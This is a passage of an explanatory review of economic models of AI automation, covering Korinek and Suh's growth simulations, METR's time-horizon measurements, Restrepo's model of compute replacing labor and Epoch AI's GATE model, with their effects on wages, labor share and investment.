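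In the burst scenario, AI quickly learns most office work, for example, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse because there are suddenly too many workers for the remaining human tasks and too few machines for the tasks AI can do. Once the economy has built enough machines, labor becomes scarce again and wages rise. A worker who lost income in year 3 could not tell from wages alone whether the loss was permanent.

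Falling wages don't make anyone poor in the simulations, because a single household does all the work and owns all the capital. In a real economy, people without savings would have only their wages. Wages could also diverge. In an extension where workers differ in the most complex task they can do, those the index has passed earn only what machines earn, while the shrinking group above it earns more and more.

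Korinek and Suh also asked what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government would start slowing automation in year 14, and wages would then keep growing exponentially. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually grow to nearly everything the economy could have produced.

### Where the 18 percent comes from

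Once machines can do everything, long-run growth in this model is

g = (A − ρ − δ) / η

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, ρ is how much households discount the future, and η measures how reluctant they are to let consumption change over time. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, ρ at 0.04, δ at 0.10 and η at 2, so growth is (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2, or 18 percent.

The growth rate here depends mostly on A, the amount one unit of capital produces in a year when no human labor is needed. Korinek and Suh call their parameter values standard, but A only sets the units of measurement in most growth models, while here it determines the return on machines in an economy that nobody has seen. Growth would be 13 percent with A at 0.4 and 23 percent with A at 0.6.

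Households would also have to invest 56 percent of output. In the model they choose to, because capital earns 50 percent a year before depreciation, compared with about 16 percent at the start. If they invested 30 percent instead, growth would be 5 percent. The illustration based on Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed much less investment and machines twice as productive, so its 16 percent growth is close to this model's 18 percent only by coincidence. Either result supports little more than the claim that growth could reach double digits if machines are productive and people save a lot.

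The dates have even less support. In May 2023, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated that AGI would arrive in five to 20 years, and Korinek and Suh used the two ends of that range. Their model ranks tasks by how much compute they need, but they did not estimate those amounts for human tasks. They chose a distribution of tasks that makes automation finish on the date they wanted to study.

Automating a task also saves more in this model than in Acemoglu's calculation. At the paper's starting values, a worker costs 1.40 units of output a year and the capital that could replace the worker rents for 0.16, so automating a task cuts its cost by 89 percent. The trials Acemoglu used implied a saving of 27 percent on labor. Firms in the model also automate a task as soon as a machine can do it. But the model leaves out an important source of growth, because its machines never improve at the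 tasks they already do.

### Scarce materials and automated research

Capital in the basic model can grow without limit. Korinek and Suh also tried a version with an input that people cannot make more of, such as land, minerals or energy, and that accounts for 10 percent of all income. Each additional machine then adds less output than the one before, and households stop adding to the capital stock when the return falls to 14 percent. Automation continues, so it eventually outpaces capital accumulation, however slow it is. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. Output also eventually stagnates.

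This result is hard to reconcile with the past two centuries, when wages rose enormously even though land and minerals were also limited. The likely reason for the mismatch is that this version holds A constant, whereas people kept finding ways to get more out of the same land. The result is best read as a warning about automation without any other progress.

Korinek and Suh let A rise in a different extension, where research is also made up of tasks that machines gradually take over. More output pays for more machines, the machines make discoveries, and the discoveries raise output. If β_R is the share of research tasks that machines do, growth runs away once

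β_R / [(1−β) × (1−θ)] > 1

Here θ measures how past discoveries affect the next one, and a negative value means ideas get harder to find. With θ at −2 and half of research automated, machines would have to do more than 83 percent of production tasks to cross the threshold. Past it, output in the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. Wages also rise, because even a worker whom machines can fully replace earns at least A, which is now growing.

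The proof sets σ at 1 in both production and research, so no task can become a bottleneck, which is the most important obstacle elsewhere in the paper. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to eventually limit both production and research, but they did not build a model with both effects.

### Evidence that the index is rising

Trends in computing power are only indirect evidence that machines can do more kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this ability more directly with what it calls a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

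According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity first do the tasks under time pressure, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Then the AI model tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, of the form

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (T/H)^b]

where T is the human time, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. A model that completes 90 percent of ten-minute tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 19 percent of ten-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours. It may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task, since AI models usually work several times faster than people.

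*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had found horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years.

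METR needed the newer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. Of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) was using in January, only 31 took a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Many of the human times for long tasks were also guesses, because nobody had been timed doing them. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought this much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original prediction, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the tasks had changed.

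The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analyst using the name ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. The analyst could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, whose times would understate the tasks' difficulty and distort the trend.

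Doubling the time a task takes a human also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Part of the early progress was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. This doesn't weaken the recent figures, which concern much longer tasks.

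### From test tasks to the economy's tasks

Even within METR's tests, AI's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do every task that takes a person less than 27 hours, a category that includes nearly all the economy's tasks.

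The tests also leave out much of what makes work difficult. They come mostly from software and related fields, and each task has full instructions and an answer that a program can check, so a person new to the company could do it. An experienced employee draws on years of context, deals with other people and often has no clear measure of success. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

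Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because AI companies can then train models by rewarding correct results. The November tests included some work that a computer cannot check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One would expect a long tail to include tasks like these.

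Inside AI companies, too, models seem to handle shorter tasks than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time on METR-style tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. The test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to reconstruct the test-based horizons from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the reconstruction alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

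A broader survey, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found different results. Experienced workers graded AI answers on more than 6,000 tasks that involve text, drawn from nearly the whole range of US occupations. An answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without changes. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, leading models succeeded about 60 percent of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025.

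In the survey, the success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks that were ten times as long. The curve fitted to all the models together reaches 50 percent success at about 100 hours, although the best of them had time horizons of only an hour or two on METR's software tasks. Most tasks in the survey took between one and ten hours, and the researchers kept only those where GPT-4 estimated that AI would save at least 10 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show that these models could do 100 hours of real work. The contrast does show that a time horizon measured on one set of tasks can't be applied to another.

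These results also raise a problem for Korinek and Suh's single ranking of tasks, in which machines can do everything below a line and nothing above it. In the survey, AI models completed a fair share of both short and long tasks. Average success ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in the text-based parts of installation and repair, and task length had no clear effect in about half of the occupational groups. If this pattern holds generally, automation will come more from a slow rise in reliability across all tasks than from AI mastering them in order. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 if the recent pace continues, which they consider an upper bound. If AI gets a task right nine times in ten, a person may still have to find the errors, so the task would not yet count as automated in Korinek and Suh's model.

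Even a perfect measure of the automation index would not determine the effect on growth. Suppose the index rises tenfold each year, as METR's horizon has recently done, and human tasks are unbounded. If each tenfold rise lets machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining human tasks, output grows by 2 percent a year, the same as under business as usual. If it lets them take over 9 percent, output grows by 18 percent a year. METR has measured how fast models are improving on one set of tasks, but nobody has measured what share of the economy's remaining tasks the next improvements would automate.

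## Computing power as a substitute for workers

Korinek and Suh let one unit of capital replace one worker in any task that machines can do. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, the Yale economist who earlier worked with Acemoglu on new tasks, instead treats AI as software that turns compute into work, with some kinds of work needing far more compute than others. An economy with such software can expand its labor supply by building more chips, so labor, the slow-growing input in the older models, grows as fast as compute.

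### Two premises and one equation

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to do what one person does. If replacing a translator takes 5 units of compute, then 20 translators and 50 units of compute together do the work of 30 translators.

His first premise is that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work. He defines AGI as this condition, in which people know how to do any job with enough compute, although for some jobs the compute may cost too much to be worth using. His second premise is that total compute grows without limit.

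In support of the second premise, Restrepo notes that the world's computers could perform about 10^15 operations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 now. He cites an estimate that they could one day reach 10^54. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^16 to 10^18, so if AGI arrived tomorrow and needed as much compute as a brain, today's computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. But if AI could do a desk job with 10^13 operations a second, the same computers could replace 100 million people. The model's timing depends on how much compute AI needs to do each kind of work (α), which nobody has measured for most kinds.

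### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without ever more of that work or an ever higher price for it. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow forever while the amount of that work and its price both stay within limits.

Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck covers more than tasks that limit output. In the clinic example with σ at 2, extra scans could raise output forever, but the value of each examination would also rise without limit, so he would still call examinations a bottleneck. The standard formula with a constant σ makes every task a bottleneck in this sense, unless tasks are perfect substitutes. Pottery is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would pay for another pot, however rich they became.

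Restrepo suggests that producing energy, growing food, doing science and keeping order are bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging court cases may be supplementary. He offers both lists only as illustrations. The second is doubtful, because Baumol's cost disease seems to keep making restaurant meals and legal services more expensive.

Restrepo proves that AI eventually works on every bottleneck. If only people worked on one of them, their work would become more and more valuable, because their number is fixed while everything else grows with compute. Eventually, one person's work would be worth more than the α units of compute needed to replicate it could produce elsewhere, so moving compute into that work would raise output. People may continue to do it alongside AI.

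This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which two trading countries gain when each specializes. Restrepo replies that even in the textbook model, a country much larger than its partner makes both goods, and that AI eventually becomes like the much larger country.

### Why output becomes a sum

A simple example is an economy that makes only houses. Each house takes one worker-year of design and one of construction, and neither can replace the other, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) is zero. There are 100 workers, who can all do either job, and each house is worth $100,000. Without AI, 50 workers design and 50 build, and they finish 50 houses a year. Each worker adds half a house, so the wage is $50,000.

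Now suppose AI can design a house with 2 units of compute and build one with 8. Ten units then produce a whole house, so one unit is worth $10,000. A person who designs saves 2 units of compute, while a person who builds saves 8. Once there are at least 200 units, enough to design 100 houses, all 100 people build. Together they contribute as much as 800 units of compute would, and output is

Y = $10,000 × (Q + 800)

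The general version is Y = A × (Q + αL), where A is now the output from one unit of compute and α is the compute needed to replace a worker in the hardest-to-automate job that worker can do. With several kinds of workers, each group adds its own αL. Restrepo shows that bottleneck work leads to this sum for any value of σ, as long as doubling every input doubles output. A shortage of builders can't hold the economy back, because compute can move from design to construction until the two are in balance.

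The table shows what happens in the house economy as compute doubles.

| Compute | Output | Rise in output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | $16 million | – | $80,000 | 50% |
| 1,600 | $24 million | 50% | $80,000 | 33% |
| 3,200 | $40 million | 67% | $80,000 | 20% |
| 6,400 | $72 million | 80% | $80,000 | 11% |
| 12,800 | $136 million | 89% | $80,000 | 6% |
| 25,600 | $264 million | 94% | $80,000 | 3% |

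The first doubling of compute raises output by only half, because people still contribute a large part of the total. By the last row, their 800 units are a very small share of the total, so doubling compute nearly doubles output. In the long run, output therefore grows at the same rate as compute.

### What a worker is worth

No firm would pay a builder more than $80,000, because 8 units of compute do the same work for that price. Competition keeps the wage from falling below $80,000, since every builder frees 8 units for use elsewhere. The wage is therefore A × α, which doesn't depend on the total amount of compute. Workers together earn $8 million a year in every row of the table, while output grows without limit, so the labor share tends to zero.

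Supplementary jobs can last forever, but the cap still prevents their wages from rising indefinitely. Suppose the house economy also had musicians, and replacing one took 12 units of compute, worth $120,000. If audiences valued another year of music at $60,000, nobody would use that much compute to produce it, and musicians would keep their jobs and earn $60,000. If the value rose above $120,000, AI would start to replace them. In a July 2025 draft, Restrepo derives this as an inequality: work that people keep to themselves must pay less than A × α, or somebody would automate it.

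The effect of better algorithms on wages depends on which tasks they improve. If the compute needed for both design and construction halved, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, but each builder would save half as many units, so the wage would stay at $80,000. If only construction needed less compute, falling from 8 units to 2, the wage would drop to $50,000. People earn the most in this model when AI remains very inefficient at something they can do.

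If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain uses, replacing the world's 8 billion people would take between 10^26 and 10^28 operations a second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, starting from Restrepo's 10^21, computing capacity would match that of all human brains in roughly 12 to 17 years. The labor share would then be about half, and five years later about 1 percent. This calculation is rough and assumes that AGI exists by then. The capacity to run AI agents, which is closer to a count of artificial workers, had grown faster, by 4.6-fold in the same year.

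### Higher wages or a collapse

Restrepo also proves that total wages under AGI are at least as high as they were before it. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI, they would produce and earn as much as they did then. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already allocate work to maximize output, so the move can't raise it, and wages under AGI must be at least as high as before.

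In Korinek and Suh's simulations, by contrast, full automation cuts wages by nearly two-thirds. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Restrepo's comparison begins with an economy that has no compute and no automation. Korinek and Suh begin with machines already doing 61 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per worker, which makes labor scarce and expensive. If that starting wage is set to 100, their equations give a wage of 36 both with no automation and with full automation.

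The house economy can show both results. Suppose compute is plentiful and AI learns to design houses before it learns to build them. All 100 people then build, and each extra builder adds a whole house, so the wage rises from $50,000 to $100,000. When AI learns to build as well, the wage falls 20 percent to $80,000, which is still 60 percent higher than before AI.

Wages also depend on how much compute it takes to replace a person in each job. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines replace people one for one, so no job is left in which people are especially hard to replace. If design and construction each took 5 units of compute, the wage in the house economy would likewise end at $50,000, the same as before AI.

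Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI assumes that workers need no tools, so it is weaker when production requires capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, each worker starts with 4.6 units of machinery, which rents for 0.16 a unit. After full automation the rent rises to 0.50, because machines have become more useful elsewhere. Workers who tried to recreate the old economy would each pay 2.30 units of output in rent and produce only 2.14. If they owned the machines, they would be better off than before, since they could rent them out for 2.30 and earn another 0.50 by working. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other finite resources, but he expects AGI to increase the supply of some of them, such as energy. He also points out that the sum of wages and returns to those resources would still rise, though this helps workers only if they own some of the resources.

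The two models also cover different stretches of time. Restrepo's main results describe where the economy ends up, but he sketches two ways of getting there. If AI learns to do jobs before there are enough chips for it to do them, total wages rise smoothly, although pay in an occupation can fall for a while as AI takes over part of it. If chips are plentiful but algorithms are lacking, firms adopt each breakthrough at once, and wages jump up or down. Workers always take a sudden pay cut when AI learns their last remaining task, as the builders did. The second path is closer to Korinek and Suh's simulations.

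Restrepo's theorem gives people who now have jobs little reason to expect that they will be better off than they are today. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, a published response to his paper, and call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point to historical evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute.

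### Physical work

One objection to the first premise is that compute can't lay bricks. Restrepo replies that computers can control machines, and that Q can stand for a bundle of compute and energy where the work requires it. This changes the model more than he admits. If every AI builder also needs an excavator, doubling the number of chips won't produce more houses without more excavators. AI could help make excavators too, but Q would then be something like Korinek and Suh's capital, which people accumulate by saving, and past growth in the number of chips would be a poor guide to how fast Q grows.

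Automating physical work may also take a lot of computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking, are hard for computers. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of mental work takes 10^14 operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. The example gives each kind of work half the weight in output, sets σ to 1, and assumes that compute grows by about 22 percent a year.

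AI takes over mental work after about 12 years, and the labor share settles near one-half. Physical work follows after about 92 years. Bara then puts the labor share at zero by year 100. Restrepo's equation would instead give about 17 percent, because workers still earn the value of the computing power their work saves.

Neither date is reliable, because Bara treats an estimate of what the world's AI chips can do in a second as what they do in a year, and the example has only half a million workers. But the 81 years between the dates depend only on the cost gap and the growth rate of compute. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, the same cost gap would put the dates 17 years apart.

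In Bara's model, the labor share stays above zero forever only if compute stops growing or some essential physical task requires infinite compute. The second condition is hard to believe, since brains already control bodies with a finite amount of computation. If physical work took a lot of compute to automate, people with practical skills would have more time, perhaps decades, which matters a good deal to them, but the long-run outcome in Restrepo's economy would be the same.

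### Work valued because a person does it

Some customers may want a human however good the machine is, but Restrepo doubts that many would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew its patient perfectly and never got tired. He also doubts that many would keep a sick child from better medical care because an AI lacked the human touch. In his view, enough extra compute can make up for whatever the machine lacks, so the human touch only raises α.

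That is persuasive for therapy and medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but much less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that athletes are worth watching because of their human struggle and achievement. Cars can already cover 100 meters faster than any sprinter, but they haven't replaced sprinters in the Olympic final.

How much such work matters for the model depends on how people spend their money as they get richer. If spending on athletes eventually levels off, their work is supplementary and growth continues without them. Thompson and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker definition of AGI, under which AI only has to do enough tasks for output to grow without limit. But if people always spent 10 percent of their income on work that only a person could do, the labor share could never fall below 10 percent, and wages for that work would rise as fast as output.

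Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that richer consumers shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education. This makes the second case more plausible but doesn't settle it, because until recently those customers couldn't choose a machine instead. Korinek and Suh give two reasons why jobs that society reserves for people might not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people would be hard to defend. A robot priest with enough emotional intelligence might also be impossible to tell from a human one.

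*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the separate problem of checking what AI produces. In its model, automating work keeps getting cheaper, but verifying the results doesn't, because that takes human time and experience. In Restrepo's terms, checking would be a bottleneck with an infinite α, and people who could do it would grow rich. His definition of AGI rules this out, since checking is also work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* itself predicts that human checking won't hold output back for long, because firms will find it profitable to deploy AI systems that nobody has verified.

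### Can compute keep growing?

The second premise is based on past trends, and one of the most important, the improvement in chip performance, has slowed. According to Thompson and colleagues, microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips used for AI have improved faster, but they face the same physical limits. Once chips stop improving, doubling the compute will double the cost.

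Thompson and colleagues also argued that some abilities might need many times more compute than AI companies could afford. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score in August 2025 was 16 percent and the human average was 62 percent. The example is now weaker because AI scores on the test have since risen far above 16 percent.

The supply of compute is still growing very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Energy may be a tighter limit. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* pages. Starting from 30 gigawatts and growing 2.6-fold a year, its power use would pass the world's current electricity consumption, roughly 3,500 gigawatts, in about five years. More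 efficient chips would delay that and new power plants would allow more growth, but this pace can't last for decades without an enormous expansion of energy supply.

A ceiling on compute would stop growth in Restrepo's basic model, but the economy would not return to its earlier state. If compute in the house economy stopped at 6,400 units, output would stay at $72 million and the labor share at 11 percent. Workers could be worse off than that if they also had to compete with data centers for energy or land, as in the version of Korinek and Suh's model with a scarce input.

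Compute also costs money, but Restrepo leaves out that cost by assuming compute grows on its own. In the house economy, somebody would have to give up houses to pay for each doubling of compute, and would do so only if they expected a high enough return. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model that decision, because if the cost of automating the remaining tasks falls too slowly, investors may stop adding compute long before AI has taken over those tasks.

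## Models that join AI development, investment and output

In a third group of models, AI progress depends on how much companies spend on chips and algorithms, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, AI improves regardless of spending. What companies can spend depends on how much the economy produces. Their spending leads to the automation of more tasks, which raises output and provides money for more spending on AI.

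Tom Davidson published the forerunner of these models, a compute-centric model, in 2023. He assumed that AI trained with more compute can do more complex tasks. He then described the path of automation with two numbers. The first is the compute needed to train AI that can do everything, for which his median estimate was 10^36 operations. The second, which he called the FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), is the distance between that amount and the amount at which AI starts to affect the world economy significantly. If the gap is small, automation happens quickly. Davidson also estimated from data on graphics chips that, between 2006 and 2022, each doubling of cumulative research spending led to roughly five doublings of compute per dollar.

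*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI, uses these ideas in a model that also determines how much the economy invests. Its three modules describe how money becomes compute, compute becomes automated work, and automated work becomes output.

### Turning money into compute

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms:

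C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, set to 1 at the start of 2025. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result with half the operations, S doubles. Investment can buy more chips, better chips or better algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only once somebody buys the new chips.

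Both kinds of research follow the same equation. For chips it is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

where H is the compute a dollar buys, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that makes the starting growth rate match the real one. This is semi-endogenous growth, in which new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research. With the default values, a tenfold improvement in algorithms cuts their rate of progress by half, and restoring the old rate would take about 190 times the research spending. Chips are more forgiving. After a tenfold improvement, 3.5 times the spending is enough. Progress also slows as it approaches a ceiling, which by default is 100,000 times today's compute per dollar for chips and 10,000 times today's efficiency for software.

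Buying chips in a hurry costs extra, because factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized suppliers. If n is the new compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the bill is

cost = (list price of the existing stock) × [(1 + 2n)^4 − 1] / 8

| Compute added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost as a multiple of list price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
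| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

About 30 percent of the stock wears out each year. Operations also have a physical limit of 2 × 10^38 a year, above which their waste heat would exceed 1 percent of the energy the Earth receives from the sun.

### Turning compute into digital workers

Developers pay once to train an AI model and again each time it does some work. The two kinds of spending can partly replace each other, since a model given more compute while working can solve harder problems. Erdil and colleagues assume that increasing this working compute is useful up to 100,000-fold, and that an increase of that size improves ability as much as about 300 times more training.

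The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the compute in the largest training run, adjusted upward for this effect. Below a starting threshold, the share stays at 10 percent, representing the automation that computers had already achieved. Above it, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same number of additional tasks, until the share reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5 operations.

With the default values, AI automates no new tasks until effective compute reaches a threshold of about 10^30.6 operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025 counts as 10^28.2 after the adjustment, so effective compute has to grow about 230-fold to reach the threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates another 15 percent of all tasks.

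The results all depend on the figure for how much computation it would take to train AI to do all human work, which is close to a guess. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, and Erdil and colleagues allow values from 10^33 to 10^41. The default is about three trillion times the 10^24 operations that Cotra estimates a person's brain performs in the first 30 years of life, though one person can do only some of the work that the AI would.

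A task that AI can do still needs compute to run it. The model counts digital workers:

N = compute assigned to the task / compute needed to match one person

The denominator assigns numerical values to Restrepo's α. It rises from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, which Erdil and colleagues based on software that reads printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, which they based on the brain. The compute available at the start of 2025, about 10^28 operations a year, could run 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. Tasks at the edge of what AI can do need up to 100,000 times as much compute as these minimums, because a model that is too small for a task needs extra compute when it runs.

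### Turning output back into investment

Digital and human workers add up within each task, and the tasks combine into a total labor input E with σ at 0.61. Output is then

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is all capital other than AI chips. TFP, here A, stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding workers. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but the default leaves it out.

The value of σ has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues took it from a review of studies that measured how easily capital replaces labor in the US economy, which is at best a rough proxy for how easily one task replaces another. The output equation sets the elasticity between capital and the labor input at 1, which is higher than the studies found.

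A single imaginary planner makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides output among consumption and four kinds of investment (AI chips, other capital, chip research and software research) and divides compute between training AI and running it. The planner tries to maximize the value of lifetime consumption to a typical household, which values next year's consumption 5 percent less than this year's. No formula gives the answer, so a computer starts with a guess covering 160 years of decisions and adjusts it until it finds no further improvement.

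By default, the planner also knows the future, including that every task will become automatable and how much compute each will take.

### What the default settings produce

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in their default simulation passes 20 percent a year when AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. Growth becomes explosive, passing 30 percent a year, when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. They had expected explosive growth, but closer to full automation.

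The reason is mostly the speed of automation. If digital workers are plentiful and people move to the remaining tasks, raising the automated share from 30 to 40 percent increases the labor input by 48 percent and output by 29 percent, even with no new capital of other kinds. The economy grows 29 percent if that takes one year, while the same change spread over ten years adds 2.6 percent a year. Bottlenecks reduce the gain from each step, but even at the lowest σ the model allows, 0.17, the same step in one year raises output by 13 percent.

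In the default simulation the steps come very fast, and world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely and "far too aggressive to be plausible". They tried to tame the model with three optional changes:

- AI developers get only a fraction of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks.
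- Workers whose task AI takes over never find another one.

With all three changes and AI able to do 40 percent of tasks, the economy still grows 12 percent a year, about as fast as East Asian economies did at their peak. Growth becomes explosive at around full automation. The change to the job market is harsher than anything likely to happen, so job market friction probably can't explain why the default results look wrong.

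### A planner who would spend $25 trillion

The planner invests a startling amount in AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article announcing the model, puts it at nearly $20 trillion a year from the start, and Potlogea and Ho put the optimal amount for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Since the world saves about 27 percent of its output, the planner would put nearly all of the world's savings into AI.

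Erdil and colleagues estimated that the major AI firms actually spent about $200 billion in 2024, less than one-hundredth of the planner's figure. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners pledged to their Stargate data center project is only 2 percent of that figure.

Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, reaching that point a year sooner would be worth an enormous amount, and a planner who is certain of the outcome would spend a great deal to do so, even with sharply diminishing returns. With the default starting values, raising chip spending from $200 billion to $20 trillion a year would add only about four times as many chips.

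Real investors face a very different calculation. Suppose an investor sees a 10 percent chance that more spending would bring full automation a year closer, and expects to keep a tenth of the $50 trillion. The extra spending is then worth at most $500 billion to that investor. The figures are illustrative, but an investor could take full automation seriously and still spend about what companies have pledged.

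Potlogea and Ho tested part of this explanation. Letting developers keep less of the benefit of research barely changed investment in 2025. Adding doubt about whether automation would go past 30 percent lowered the total from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still more than $16 trillion. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or special taxes, may be too attached to how things have always been, or may know something the model leaves out. They can't identify the main cause, but they think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

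The huge initial investment suggests that something is wrong with the model. One likely problem is how it treats physical work. In the announcement, Epoch AI concedes that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, though much of the work would need robots, and cites the initial investment as an unrealistic result. Having to pay for robots as well as chips would greatly reduce an investor's return on the chips. The model's planner also receives the whole world's gains, whereas competition could pass most of an AI company's gains on to its customers.

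### The inputs against later data

Data from 2026 provide a check on some of the inputs. The default starting values imply that $200 billion a year of chip spending multiplies the world's AI compute by 2 each year if growth is calculated in yearly steps, or by 2.7 if it is calculated continuously. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold yearly growth, which fits well with this range.

The match is partly luck, though. The model starts with AI chips worth only about $10 billion at list price, far too little for an industry that was spending $200 billion a year. It still gets the right growth rate because its adjustment costs are also far too high. Those costs imply that growing 2.6-fold in a year would push the cost of chips to at least 15 times list price, and nothing close to that happened. If the industry can expand more cheaply than those costs imply, that is a reason to expect more compute for a given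 amount of spending than the model predicts.

The model can also be run with the measured growth rate of capacity in place of the planner's choices. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, training keeps using the same share of it, and algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every year, roughly their pace at the start of the simulation, then effective compute grows about fivefold a year. On the default automation curve, AI starts to automate new tasks in 2028, reaches 30 percent of tasks in 2030 and can do all of them by about 2036. If algorithmic progress slows as the model's research equation implies, AI reaches 30 percent of tasks in roughly 2031 and all of them by roughly 2040.

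If the automation curve is right and compute keeps growing at its ordinary rate, full automation still arrives within about 15 years. The early dates therefore don't result only from the planner's heavy spending.

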